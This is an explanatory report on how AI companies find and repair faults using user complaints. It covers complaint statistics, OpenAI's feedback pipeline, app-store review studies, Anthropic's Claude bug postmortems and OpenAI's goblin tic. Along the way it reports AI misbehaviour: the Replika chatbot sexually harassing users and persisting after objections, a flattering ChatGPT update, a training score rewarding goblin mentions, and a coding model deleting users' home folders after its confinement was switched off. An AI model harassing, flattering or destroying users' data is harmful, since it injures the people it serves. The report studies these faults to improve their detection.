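Drug regulators often don't know how many people took a drug or how many reactions went unreported, so one of their standard tools uses only the reports themselves. This tool, the proportional reporting ratio, compares the share of reports about one drug that mention a particular reaction with the same share for other drugs. *A simulation-based comparison of drug-drug interaction signal detection methods* credits the ratio to Evans and colleagues, and *Privacy preserving data anonymization of spontaneous ADE reporting system dataset* says that Britain's Yellow Card scheme for reporting side effects uses it.

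The same calculation works for a new AI model. In this invented example, the company has 100,000 complaints.

| | Mention deleted files | Other complaints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 60 | 19,940 | 20,000 |
| Older models | 40 | 79,960 | 80,000 |

Deleted files come up in 60 of 20,000 complaints about the new model, or 0.3%, and in 40 of 80,000 about the older ones, or 0.05%. The ratio of these rates is 6. If the number of users doubled and all of these complaint counts doubled with it, the ratio would still be 6, so the ratio is useful to a company that is growing fast.

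A ratio based on a handful of reports can be high by chance, so researchers add other conditions. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents*, a study of antibiotics, required a ratio of at least 2, at least three cases and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from those expected if the drug made no difference. In the example, the new model accounts for a fifth of all complaints, so about 20 of the 100 complaints about deleted files would be expected to involve it. The actual number is 60, which gives a chi-squared value of about 100.

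A chi-squared value of 4 comes up by chance in roughly 1 of every 22 comparisons, and a company with many models and categories will make thousands of comparisons. The antibiotics study therefore also applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the alarms it reports. *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions* used another common rule on the European drug authorities' database, requiring at least three cases and a 95% confidence interval for the ratio entirely above 1. The interval in the example runs from about 4 to 9.

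The ratio misses faults that all the models share, because it stays near 1 however harmful the fault is. Many complaints about something else can also hide a fault. If 40,000 more people complain that the new model has an irritating tone, deleted files come up in 60 of 60,000 complaints, and the ratio falls from 6 to 2 even though the model deletes just as many files as before.

Publicity can push the ratio up. Suppose 45 of the 60 complaints arrived after a news story that named the new model. Without them, the ratio falls to 1.5. The company can't simply discard those 45, because some may come from people who lost files and learned why from the story. But it can check the dates and the conversations.

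A change in who complains can create a false pattern too. Suppose only programmers let the chatbot touch their files, and they adopted the new model first. Deleted files come up in 60 of their 12,000 complaints about the new model and 40 of their 8,000 about the older ones. Both rates are 0.5%, so the ratio is 1 and the new model is no worse. *Reducing the noise* tested a similar method on medicines, comparing each drug with others from the same therapeutic area. A company can compare complaints within one group of users only if it knows something about the people who complain, and anonymous ratings make that difficult.

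Staff can use these two tests to choose which 60 of 100,000 complaints to read first, but neither test can establish that the model is at fault.

### OpenAI's feedback pipeline

To count complaints about deleted files, somebody has to recognise that "it wiped my project" in a support ticket and "my folder is empty" on Reddit describe the same kind of problem. OpenAI has automated much of this work. Stuart Sy described the system in the conference talk mentioned earlier, which Arize's *The AI Agent Evals Conference* lists as "Harnessing the customer feedback loop".

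OpenAI began by putting all its feedback in one place. Teams had kept it in separate spreadsheets, databases and data pipelines, and each team tended to look at the sources closest to it. The sources are biased in different ways. According to Arize, developers' opinions show up quickly on Reddit and X, while a broken connection to another service is more likely to lead to a support ticket, and sales calls mostly reflect the views of large customers. Arize recommends labeling every item with its source, so that nobody mistakes a burst of Reddit posts for the opinion of users in general.

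A language model then sorts each item into a fixed set of categories with several levels. For example, a complaint about the goblin habit might go under response quality, then relevance, then style. Because every team uses the same categories, OpenAI can track how many items fall into each one over time, which shows which categories are growing and provides the counts required for the statistical tests above.

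Fixed categories work only for problems somebody has anticipated. "What if you have no goblin node?" Sy asked. Without one, complaints about goblins would slightly raise the total for style, and nobody looking at that total would learn why. Complaints about dangerous medical advice could go unnoticed in the same way within a large category for inaccurate answers.

OpenAI therefore also groups complaints without using the categories. Software turns each complaint into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that complaints about similar things get similar numbers. "It told my dad to quit his tablets" and "said I could just drop the beta blockers" share almost no words but should end up close together. The software finds each complaint's nearest neighbours, and complaints with many neighbours in common form a cluster. A language model helps judge the clusters. The search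 covers a rolling window, such as the past week, and ignores clusters that are too small or too loose.

The time window and the minimum cluster size determine what the search can find. If the minimum is 10 complaints, a one-week search will miss a fault that causes 3 complaints a week, but a four-week search will catch it. ZenML points out that the talk didn't explain how OpenAI chooses or checks these settings. Rare harms are the most likely to fall below the minimum, even when they are serious. Complaints from people in a mental health crisis may also fail to cluster, because each person describes the experience in their own terms. The complaint to the FTC about a stolen "soulprint" might not be grouped with the one about spiritual mentorship, even if the model behaved similarly in both cases.

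The system can alert the responsible team to a new cluster or a sudden rise in a category. An employee who has seen a post on social media can also check whether other users have reported the same problem. AI agents can run these searches on a schedule, open tickets in the engineers' task lists, look for the cause and propose code changes.

Sy gave one example of the whole process. Someone forwarded a screenshot of an image that had displayed strangely in ChatGPT's voice mode, without explaining how to reproduce the fault. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, searched for similar feedback and found conversations that led it to the right logs. It then traced the fault to the code and wrote a report and a proposed fix. With only the screenshot, someone would have had to go on what Arize calls a scavenger hunt through support queues and logs.

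The only other published results are the larger volume of feedback that OpenAI gets by inferring complaints from conversations, and a few examples from an older tool for analysing support tickets. OpenAI (2025) says this tool gave product teams the main themes in feedback on GPT-5 within days instead of weeks. It also helped trace business customers' slower adoption of connectors, which link ChatGPT to other software, to a bug in the set-up process.

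The evidence on accuracy is weaker. To check the older tool, OpenAI's staff classified tickets by hand and its data scientists built separate models. OpenAI says "the results lined up" but gives no figures. Managers later compared the tool's findings with what they were already hearing and trusted it more when the two matched. That is a poor way to check a warning system, because its most valuable findings are the ones nobody has heard yet.

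Neither summary of Sy's talk covers how often the newer system miscategorizes a complaint, how many of its clusters are meaningless, or how long after the first complaint it detects a fault. ZenML adds that it is unclear what share of the proposed code changes engineers accept. None of the examples involves harm to a user. The system could probably find a cluster of complaints about medicines as easily as one about goblins, but OpenAI has not shown that it does.

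Sy argued that a fix should be judged by whether complaints about the problem decline afterwards. This is a sensible standard, although a decline can be misleading too. Arize warns that an update to the sorting software can look like a change in users' experience, and that a fault may disappear from one category and reappear in another. It recommends re-sorting old complaints with the new software, dividing complaint counts by traffic and watching neighbouring categories.

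### Random-chat apps and the reviews nobody read

Most complaint data is private, so outsiders can't check whether a company has overlooked a pattern. App stores are an exception because anybody can read the reviews. In 2019 the Washington Post used these reviews to investigate six random-chat apps, which connect strangers by video or text. The full article appears in the Daily Herald as *Apple says its App Store is 'a safe and trusted place'*.

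The Post ran a machine-learning algorithm over more than 130,000 reviews in Apple's App Store to find those that reported unwanted sexual content, racism or bullying. Reporters then read the more than 1,500 reviews that mentioned uncomfortable sexual situations. Many reviewers said they were under 18 or were worried about users who were. Apple had approved Monkey, then the store's tenth most popular social networking app, for children aged 12, but about 2% of its reviews described unwanted sexual experiences. For another app, ChatLive, the share was at least 19%.

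We can't tell from these figures what share of users had such an experience, since few people write reviews. But across all six apps, a little over 1% of reviews described one, so ChatLive's share was about 16 times the average. Even a crude version of the proportional reporting ratio would have ranked ChatLive first for investigation.

Phillip Shoemaker, who ran Apple's app review team until 2016, told the Post that the company did not read store reviews for signs that an app was breaking its rules. "Ideally what you want is a bot to go through the reviews," he said. Katie Brandner, a mother in New Orleans, had found hundreds of messages from older men on her 14-year-old daughter's phone, many with sexually explicit photos. She complained to the app's developer, Yubo, and posted a review that she hoped Apple might see, but neither company responded.

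Apple told the Post that it takes all reports of inappropriate contact extremely seriously and gives developers a chance to comply before it removes an app. Monkey's minimum age rose to 17 that week, after the Post's inquiries. The change probably protected few children, because the Post found that an iPhone set up for a 9-year-old could download adult apps without restriction.

The Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* still found random-chat apps in the App Store despite Apple's ban on "Chatroulette-style experiences". One app let in a simulated 14-year-old without asking for an age, and more than a dozen of its reviews mentioned pornographic content or users exposing themselves. In 2025 Apple and Google removed another such app, OmeTV, after a report by Australia's online safety regulator, which was more effective than years of public complaints had been. In 2026 Apple added "random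 or anonymous chat" to the kinds of app it may remove without notice, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple says 'random or anonymous chat' apps no longer welcome*.

### Apple's report button

A review is an awkward way to alert Apple, since it is mainly a message to other customers. Apple once had a "Report a Problem" button on each app's page, removed it, and brought it back with iOS 15 in October 2021. According to TechSpot's *Apple quietly adds an App Store feature for reporting scam apps*, the button leads to a website where users can ask for a refund or report a fault in the app, a scam, or abusive or illegal content. The site identifies the app automatically, so the user doesn't have to describe it.

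According to the announcement that iClarified reproduced, the button at first appeared only in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, though users everywhere could choose the new options for scams and offensive content on the website. Users also had to install an app before they could report it. 9to5Mac noted that someone who recognised a paid app as a scam would have to buy it first. The same rule would have stopped Brandner from reporting Yubo from her own phone unless she installed it there.

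9to5Mac also mentions a guess, posted on Twitter, that Apple removed the original button to avoid legal liability for problems it knew about and didn't fix immediately. Apple has not confirmed this. If the guess is right, any company with a complaint form, including one that sells a chatbot, could have the same motive to make complaining harder.

### How much app reviews reveal

Reading reviews is worthwhile only if enough of them are specific. AlMulla, Assi and Hassan (2025), in *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps*, collected reviews of generative AI apps and kept those posted after each app added its AI features. Of the 2.44 million Google Play reviews they kept, 37% were no more than three words long. A language model then removed generic remarks that gave no reason or detail, which left just over a million informative reviews, or 42%. The share was 58%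 in Apple's store.

Many informative reviews explain what the writer likes about an app. For the same AI apps, reviews that discuss how well the AI performs average 4.2 stars on Google Play and 3.3 on Apple's store. Google Play reviewers who describe an emotional bond with a chatbot tend to write about companionship, while those on Apple's store more often mention addiction or damage to mental health. A developer who read only the Google Play reviews could conclude that almost nobody was worried.

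It is hard to tell whether developers act on the user reviews they read. *Towards Understanding and Detecting Fake Reviews in App Stores* (2019) cites earlier research in which developers had implemented nearly half of the features reviewers requested. But a developer may have planned a feature before anybody requested it. *The Role of User Reviews in App Updates* (2022) still described it as unclear whether developers consider reviews when preparing a new release.

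Developers' public replies give a rough idea of how they respond to reviews. AlMulla and colleagues read a sample of 96 replies and found that developers simply thanked the reviewer in 31% of them. In another 30%, they asked for more information, because reviewers often complain about a wrong answer without including the question or the answer. Developers said they were investigating in 10% of replies and reported a fix in only two (2%).

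Fast replies often had little substance, so response time alone can be a misleading measure of complaint handling. Developers of education apps replied after an average of 0.7 days, but 73% of their sampled replies were acknowledgements and thank-yous. Game developers took 45 days on average, but 30% of their replies confirmed a fix, apparently because they waited until they had one.

Developers also reply less to complaints they can't easily resolve. Their reply rate to reviews about emotional connection fell from 55% in 2022 to below 2% after 2024, while the reviews began to mention addiction and withdrawal from real life. Many of these reviews are favourable, so a missing reply doesn't always mean a developer ignored a problem. Still, developers seem to have become less likely to answer concerns about dependence as those concerns became more common.

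Developers replied somewhat less often to reviews about AI features than to other reviews. The median reply rate was 9.6% for reviews about AI features and 17.7% for the others, but the typical difference within the same app was only 0.7 percentage points. The gap between the medians is therefore weak evidence of how an individual developer treats the two kinds of review.

### False answers and harassment in reviews of AI apps

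Researchers looking for a particular kind of misbehaviour have to discard most reviews before anyone reads them. In *My AI is Lying to Me*, Massenon, Gambo and colleagues (2025) looked for hallucinations, which are false or nonsensical answers that a model presents as sound. They started with about 3 million reviews of 90 apps. Filtering by keywords such as "bot" and "answer" cut these to 350,000, and filtering by phrases such as "made up" and "makes no sense" cut them to 20,000. Software ranked the remaining reviews by relevance, and people examined 1,000 of the strongest candidates and confirmed 350 reports of hallucinations.

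The study puts the prevalence of such reports at about 1.75%, or 350 of 20,000 reviews. This treats the 19,000 unexamined reviews as containing no real reports, so the true share of the 20,000 is probably higher. The figure also leaves out the nearly 3 million reviews that didn't match the keywords, which could include complaints worded differently, such as "it told me the wrong dose".

Factual errors made up 38% of the reports, irrelevant or nonsensical answers 25% and invented information 15%. The study's examples include a travel guide that called Paris the capital of England and a recipe app that invented a spice called "solar-salt". Users can easily spot errors like these, but not a plausible mistake about a drug.

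Harassment is easier for the victim to recognise. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced sexual harassment*, examined Google Play reviews of Replika, a chatbot marketed as a companion. They started with 154,315 reviews posted between September 2017 and October 2023, dropped 51,730 that were very short or very long, and kept the 35,105 remaining reviews with a negative tone. A language model picked out 1,040 that seemed to describe sexual harassment by the chatbot. People checked these and confirmed 800.

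The software's precision was therefore 77%. Its recall is less certain, because people checked only the reviews it flagged, apart from a sample of 500 on which it mostly agreed with human readers. To save money, the researchers excluded reviews longer than 68 tokens, or roughly 50 words, which may have included some of the most detailed accounts. They would also have missed anyone who mentioned harassment in passing in a mostly positive review. The true number of complaints is probably well above 800.

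By reading the reviews, the researchers learned how the chatbot had failed, which a count of complaints could not have shown. In 22% of the 800 complaints, the chatbot persisted in its behaviour, sometimes after the user had objected. In another 11%, safety measures had failed, for example because Replika ignored the type of relationship the user had selected. An engineer could test for both faults. A further 12% described sexual advances as a way to entice users to pay. If those reviewers were right, the fault lay partly in how the company sold the product, and a better filter alone would not have fixed it.

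Complaints about ordinary faults can also involve harm. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) evaluated five companion apps and searched Google Play for reviews resembling each behaviour it studied. Performance problems came up most often, but users experienced a crash or delay partly as an interruption in a relationship. A triage system that files every crash under technical faults could therefore overlook somebody in distress. The researchers read only the 20 closest matches for each behaviour, so their counts don't show how common the behaviours were.

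Fake reviews make it harder to find real patterns. Which?'s *Apple App store and Google Play flooded with fake reviews*, an analysis of nearly a million reviews, found suspicious ones on up to 25% of the top 100 apps in some popular Google Play categories, and on 17% in Apple's store. Developers often buy fake reviews to make an app look better, but *Towards Understanding and Detecting Fake Reviews* found 362 bug reports in its collection of fake reviews, so a company can't assume that a review is real just because it describes a specific problem.

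The same study describes a less visible way to improve an app's public ratings. The app asks the user for a rating, and if the user chooses one star, it opens an email to the developer instead of sending the rating to the store. The complaint may reach somebody who can fix the problem, but other customers and researchers never see it. The resulting drop in bad reviews would look like an improvement in the app.

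### Google Play's flagging rule

Google's *AI-Generated Content* policy requires apps that generate content with AI to let users report or flag offensive content to the developer "without needing to exit the app". Google announced the rule in October 2023, as reported in 9to5Google's *Google Play requiring gen AI apps to let you easily report offensive* (2023). It was the first Google Play policy specifically about generative AI. The wording of the requirement was the same in May 2024 and April 2026.

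The rule requires developers to provide the button but only recommends that they use the reports to improve their filters and moderation. It sets no deadline for reading a report and doesn't require a reply. Reports go to the developer, so Google can't use them to compare apps the way the Post did with public reviews. The rule also covers only "offensive" content, which might not include polite, confident advice to stop taking heart medicine.

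Google (2024) warned developers that it could reject or remove apps that didn't meet its AI policy, including the rule on flagging. It is hard to find public evidence that Google has done so because an app lacked a flagging button. Frik and colleagues found products without any feedback mechanism, which suggests that compliance may be incomplete, but some of those products may not have been Android apps.

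There is little sign that the rule has changed anything for users either. If in-app flags were resolving complaints about offensive output, fewer such complaints should end up in store reviews. AlMulla and colleagues found that the share of reviews about content policy and censorship rose and fell, peaking around 2023 and 2026. Many of those reviewers wanted less moderation, though, so this isn't a fair test of the rule. A better test would compare the number of flags each app receives with what its developer does about them, but Google would have to collect that information first.

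Apple puts more emphasis on what developers do about harmful content. MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026) reports on a June change to Apple's rule on user-generated content, the rule under which Apple has threatened to remove Grok. If Apple finds content that breaks the rule, it will ask the developer to remove the content and submit a plan for future compliance, and it may remove the app from the store until the developer shows improvement. This gives developers a reason to read complaints before Apple does. But it depends on Apple finding the content, which Apple had failed to do even with thousands of public reviews to guide it.

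Monkey already had a way to flag users in 2019, because Apple required one. According to many reviews, the app responded to flags by separating flagged users from everyone else and matching them with each other. Some reviewers said that strangers had flagged them just to end a conversation, and that the app then connected them almost exclusively with men performing sexual acts. Checking only whether the app had a flag button would not have revealed this.

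## From a complaint to a diagnosis and a repair

Once a company notices that forty users are complaining about the same fault, its engineers try to reproduce it. This is often easy with ordinary software, because the same input usually gives the same result, but it can take weeks with a language model, even when all forty users are right.

Chance is one reason a complaint can be hard to reproduce. A chatbot picks each word partly at random, so the same question can get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. If a fault spoils 1 answer in 100, an engineer who tries the user's question ten times has about a 10% chance of seeing it, and would need about 300 tries for a 95% chance. Chance also produces complaints when nothing has changed. Suppose a model that is working normally fails a tenth of the programming tasks people give it. Of a million users who each try three tasks, about 1,000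 will see it fail all three, and they will have good reason to think it has got worse.

Average test scores are noisy too. If a change cuts a model's pass rate from 80% to 77%, engineers need roughly 2,900 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual standard of statistical significance.

People who use the same product may also have different setups. The app version, the default settings and the system prompt, which is the standing instructions the company adds to each conversation, can all differ. The hardware varies too, as Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google. An engineer's own setup may match none of the ones users are complaining about.

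Finally, the engineer may not be allowed to read the conversation. The programmer Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its privacy controls limit engineers' access to users' conversations, "in particular when those interactions are not reported to us as feedback". A thumbs-down that attaches the conversation is therefore also a form of permission to read it, unlike an angry post on Reddit.

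### Three bugs in Claude, August and September 2025

All of these difficulties occurred together in the summer of 2025, when users began to report that Claude's answers had become worse or inconsistent. In *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), Anthropic attributed the problems to three overlapping bugs in the systems that run the models and denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand.

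The first bug began on 5 August, when some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version that could handle much longer texts. This affected about 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread work among its servers made it far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. After one request went to the wrong server, the user's later messages usually went there too, so one programmer could have repeated problems while a colleague saw nothing wrong. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

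On 25 August, a wrong setting on servers with Google's chips introduced the second bug. The bug occasionally made the model likely to produce characters that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers, or code contained obvious errors.

The third bug appeared after Anthropic deployed new code for choosing the next word, also on 25 August. A model calculates a probability for every possible next word, and a fast, approximate method then selects the most likely ones. For some models and workloads, this method dropped the most likely word. The flaw was older than the new code, but a workaround from December 2024 had hidden it. Anthropic removed the workaround because it believed it had fixed the cause. The bug's behavior depended on which operations ran before and after it and on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools, so the same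 prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic's tests did not detect the problems users were describing. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The small share of affected requests must have been another reason. Even if the first bug had ruined every answer it affected, a model that normally passes 80% of its tests would have scored only 0.64 percentage points lower on average before 29 August.

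Complaints spiked on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with a routine change to the servers. Anthropic had no clear way to compare online posts with its engineers' recent changes. The complaints also seemed to contradict each other, because each bug had its own symptoms and affected different models and platforms. For example, the first bug almost never affected customers who used Claude through Google's cloud service.

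Users still helped Anthropic identify and isolate the bugs. In a status notice of 9 September, part of *Model output quality* (2025), the company thanked them for "detailed community reports". Engineers never reproduced the third bug in Sonnet 4, but they undid the change for that model as a precaution. That was sensible, since restoring the old code had little downside and waiting for proof would have left users at risk.

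### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Half a year later Anthropic received another wave of complaints, this time about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the software around the models, which were themselves unchanged.

The first change responded to complaints that Claude Code, at its default reasoning setting, sometimes thought for so long that the app seemed frozen. The setting controls how long the model reasons before it acts, and on 4 March Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium. In Anthropic's own tests, this made Claude slightly less capable and much faster. Anthropic told users about the change in a message inside the product, and people soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium, and on 7 April it restored the higher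 default.

The second change contained a bug. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so the model can see why it made each edit. On 26 March Anthropic began to clear old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, to make resuming them cheaper and quicker. The software should have cleared the reasoning once, but it did so at every later turn, and Claude went on editing files without a record of its reasons.

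Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. Others complained that their usage allowance was running out too fast. Anthropic believes the same bug caused this, because it also stopped the servers from reusing earlier work. A support desk would naturally file a complaint about allowances under billing rather than send it to the engineers investigating the forgetfulness.

The bug appeared only when someone left a session idle for an hour and then resumed it. Many of Anthropic's staff used a different build of Claude Code from the public one. An internal experiment with message queues made the bug harder to reproduce, and a separate change to how the app displays reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public build. The faulty code had already passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test and everyday use by employees.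 Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and they fixed the bug on 10 April.

The third change was a line in the system prompt. On 16 April, along with the new model Opus 4.7, Anthropic told Claude to write no more than 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, no more than 100 in its final answer. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. During the wider investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

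Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it could hardly tell the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Willison (2026) later concluded that two months of complaints had been "grounded in real problems".

The best-documented complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. According to vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, Laurenzo filed it on Claude Code's public issue tracker on 2 April, five days before Anthropic restored the higher default. Laurenzo based it on 6,852 session files containing 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls (steps in which the model reads a file, edits one or runs a command). The files showed that Claude had shifted from reading first to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower.

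Laurenzo blamed updates from February, but the earliest change in Anthropic's account dates from March. In the Hacker News thread *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied that one February change hid the model's reasoning from the screen without reducing it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concludes that Anthropic's findings don't confirm every claim in Laurenzo's analysis but closely fit the symptoms it described. Laurenzo could measure what Claude did but couldn't see what Anthropic had changed. A company that dismissed such a report because its theory was wrong would lose thousands of useful measurements.

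Anthropic thanked the people who had used the app's `/feedback` command or posted specific, reproducible examples, and said they had "ultimately allowed us to identify and fix these problems". It did not name anyone, so it is hard to know how much Laurenzo's files contributed.

Many users were less happy with how the company had treated them. The full explanation came about seven weeks after the first change, and LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) describes developers who felt dismissed in the meantime. Rajesh Jethwa, the technology chief of a software consultancy, told LeadDev that developers want to hear that somebody is investigating "even before the root cause is known". Anthropic had done this in September 2025, when it opened a public incident before it had found every bug. LeadDev described the company in 2026 as "largely silent", which is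 a little harsh given Cherny's public replies. But an early notice would have reassured users that their own code might not be the cause, and Anthropic could have used it to ask them for the details engineers needed.

### Where OpenAI's goblins came from

ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins was harmless, but it came from the model's training and was much harder to remove than a line in a prompt. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) begins with users' complaints that GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, was oddly overfamiliar. The complaints led OpenAI to look for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

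The creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and this time the company looked at where they appeared. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and the "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Mentions of goblins were therefore about 78 times as frequent per response with the Nerdy personality as without it. This is much the same comparison as the proportional reporting ratio, but OpenAI used the model's responses, so it didn't have to wait for complaints.

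OpenAI then looked for the cause. During training, software scores a model's answers, and the model becomes more likely to give the kind that score well. With help from its coding agent, Codex, OpenAI compared answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the score designed to encourage a nerdy style was higher for answers that mentioned the creatures.

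That explained the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins were also increasing outside it. OpenAI tracked these mentions through training and found that they grew by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. A style that earns rewards in one setting can spread to others, especially if the company reuses the model's answers as examples in later training. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the training examples for GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

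OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the score that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tried it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction that suppresses them without removing the underlying habit. OpenAI also published a command that lets users turn the goblins back on.

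Investigators were lucky that the symptom was a rare word. They could count how often "goblin" appeared in millions of answers without judging whether each answer was good. If the same training had taught the model to approve of whatever a patient proposed to do with a prescription, they would have had no single word to search for.

### Days from change to repair

| Fault | Introduced | Repaired | Days |
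|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Claude: stray characters (Sonnet 4) | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Claude: likeliest word lost (Haiku 3.5) | 25 August 2025 | 4 September | 10 |
| Claude: likeliest word lost (Opus 3) | 25 August 2025 | 12 September | 18 |
| Claude Code: lower default effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
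| Claude Code: memory bug | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Claude Code: length instruction | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |
| ChatGPT: goblins | by November 2025 | Nerdy personality withdrawn in mid-March 2026 | about 4 months, and GPT-5.5 still needed an instruction |

The dates for the 2025 bugs mark when Anthropic fixed its own service or restored the old code. It finished rolling out the routing fix to other companies' platforms about two weeks later.

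Anthropic removed the length instruction in four days in April because engineers were already searching for faults when the company introduced it. They found the problem with a broader test, and fixing it only required deleting a sentence. So the people who had complained about the older faults in March probably deserve some of the credit for the quick repair.

The lower default took the longest to fix of the Claude Code faults, though it needed no diagnosis because Anthropic knew what it had changed and had told users. Anthropic spent the 34 days learning that many users disliked the tradeoff and trying to keep the lower default by making the menu clearer. A thumbs-down count could have shown that people were unhappy, but users had to say that they would rather wait for a better answer.

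Reproducing the memory bug took up much of the delay in fixing it. The routing bug, by contrast, affected too few requests to stand out for 24 days, and after it grew twentyfold Anthropic corrected it within six days. An earlier fault in Opus 4 and 4.1 had lasted only 56.5 hours, according to Willison (2025).

A company can reverse a setting, a prompt or server code as soon as it knows which one caused the problem. It can also restore the previous version of a model if it still has it, as OpenAI did within days of the 2025 update that made ChatGPT flattering. The goblin habit could not be fixed as quickly, because it had developed over several model generations and was already in the training data for the next one.

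These times are probably shorter than for most misbehaviour, because the faults were visible and many of the people who met them were programmers, who notice when code stops working, keep logs and know how to write a bug report. They also had a public issue tracker where they could see that others had the same problem. A patient who gets bad advice about heart medicine has no such logs to compare it with. Even programmers miss some faults. One Reddit user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a drop in quality is obvious when someone is working with Claude Code directly, but in an automated process it can go unnoticed until "3 tasks downstream". The cases outsiders hear about are also a biased sample, since companies are more likely to publish an investigation that found an answer.

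### What makes a report usable

Two invented complaints about the memory bug show what engineers need. One user writes, "Claude has got stupid this week." Another gives the version number, attaches the conversation, and writes, "I left a session open over lunch on 2 April. When I came back, it read the same file four times and forgot why it had changed it. A new session was fine."

The time lets engineers look for a change made shortly before the problem began, as they could have done with the spike of 29 August. The version lets them run the same software and check whether the user already had the repair. The conversation shows what the model did, and having the user attach it deals with the privacy problem. The comparison with a new session is the most valuable detail here because it points to the idle hour, which the user might not have suspected.

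OpenAI improved the way users report problems with Codex in October 2025, after complaints that it had got worse since a new model launched in September. The company's usage figures showed nothing wrong. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the team rebuilt the `/feedback` command so that users could choose between a bug, a good result, a bad result and something else, and add an explanation. The command also let engineers trace a conversation to the hardware that had produced it. They were soon triaging more than 100 issues a day.

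OpenAI also moved all its employees to the same setup as the public, nearly six months before Anthropic promised to do this with more of its staff. Engineers began removing optional switches from the software, starting with more than 60, so that the setup would vary less from user to user.

OpenAI found no single large fault. It removed some older hardware that performed slightly worse. Codex was summarising long conversations more often to save space, and each summary reduced its accuracy. A bug in the software that constrains the model's output made it switch language in the middle of an answer, in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Users had also connected Codex to more outside tools, while OpenAI's tests favoured simpler setups. So a user could be right that Codex had got worse for them, even though the model was the same and the main cause was a longer conversation or a more complicated setup.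 Engineers therefore need to ask how the user's own work has changed, although the question can sound like blaming the customer.

Vague complaints kept coming. In *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, the first user admits to having no "solid empirical evidence". Others agree but report different problems, including ignored instructions, slowness and a program that gets stuck. Support replies that OpenAI has released a fix. One user asks when, because without a date nobody can compare results before and after. Several say the trouble continues. Support then asks them to reproduce it in a new chat, copy the session's ID, send `/feedback`, email a support request and post the case number in the thread.

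The instructions are right to ask for the session ID, but telling users to start a new chat could hide the fault. Anthropic's memory bug appeared only in old sessions and the fault in Codex's summaries only in long ones, so both would have disappeared for a user who followed these instructions. Engineers should ask for the original session first and a fresh one for comparison. Some users will also give up if they have to complete five separate steps, and a single button could collect the ID, the version and the time automatically.

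When the harm is unmistakable, a few good reports can be enough for a diagnosis. In July 2026 developers complained that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files. The OECD's collection of AI incidents has an entry dated 12 July, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, counted three developers who gave separate accounts. By 16 July Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI could explain how the deletions usually happened, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. Usually, the user had given Codex full access to the computer and had turned off the protections that confine it to one area. The model then tried to make a temporary folder by changing the setting that tells programs where the user's home folder is, and deleted the real home folder by mistake.

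Sottiaux mentioned only "a handful of reports". A statistical alarm set to go off at 12 complaints in a day would have missed them all. But losing a home folder is clearly not ordinary variation, and each report included commands that engineers could examine.

AI can speed up the search through logs, as Codex did in the goblin case. *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (Palcuie, 2026), a talk by a reliability engineer at Anthropic, rates AI highly for that work but finds that it still struggles to tell a cause from a coincidence. This matters most when a company changes several things at once. Anthropic made at least three relevant changes between 25 and 29 August 2025, just before the complaints peaked.

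### Turning a repaired fault into a permanent test

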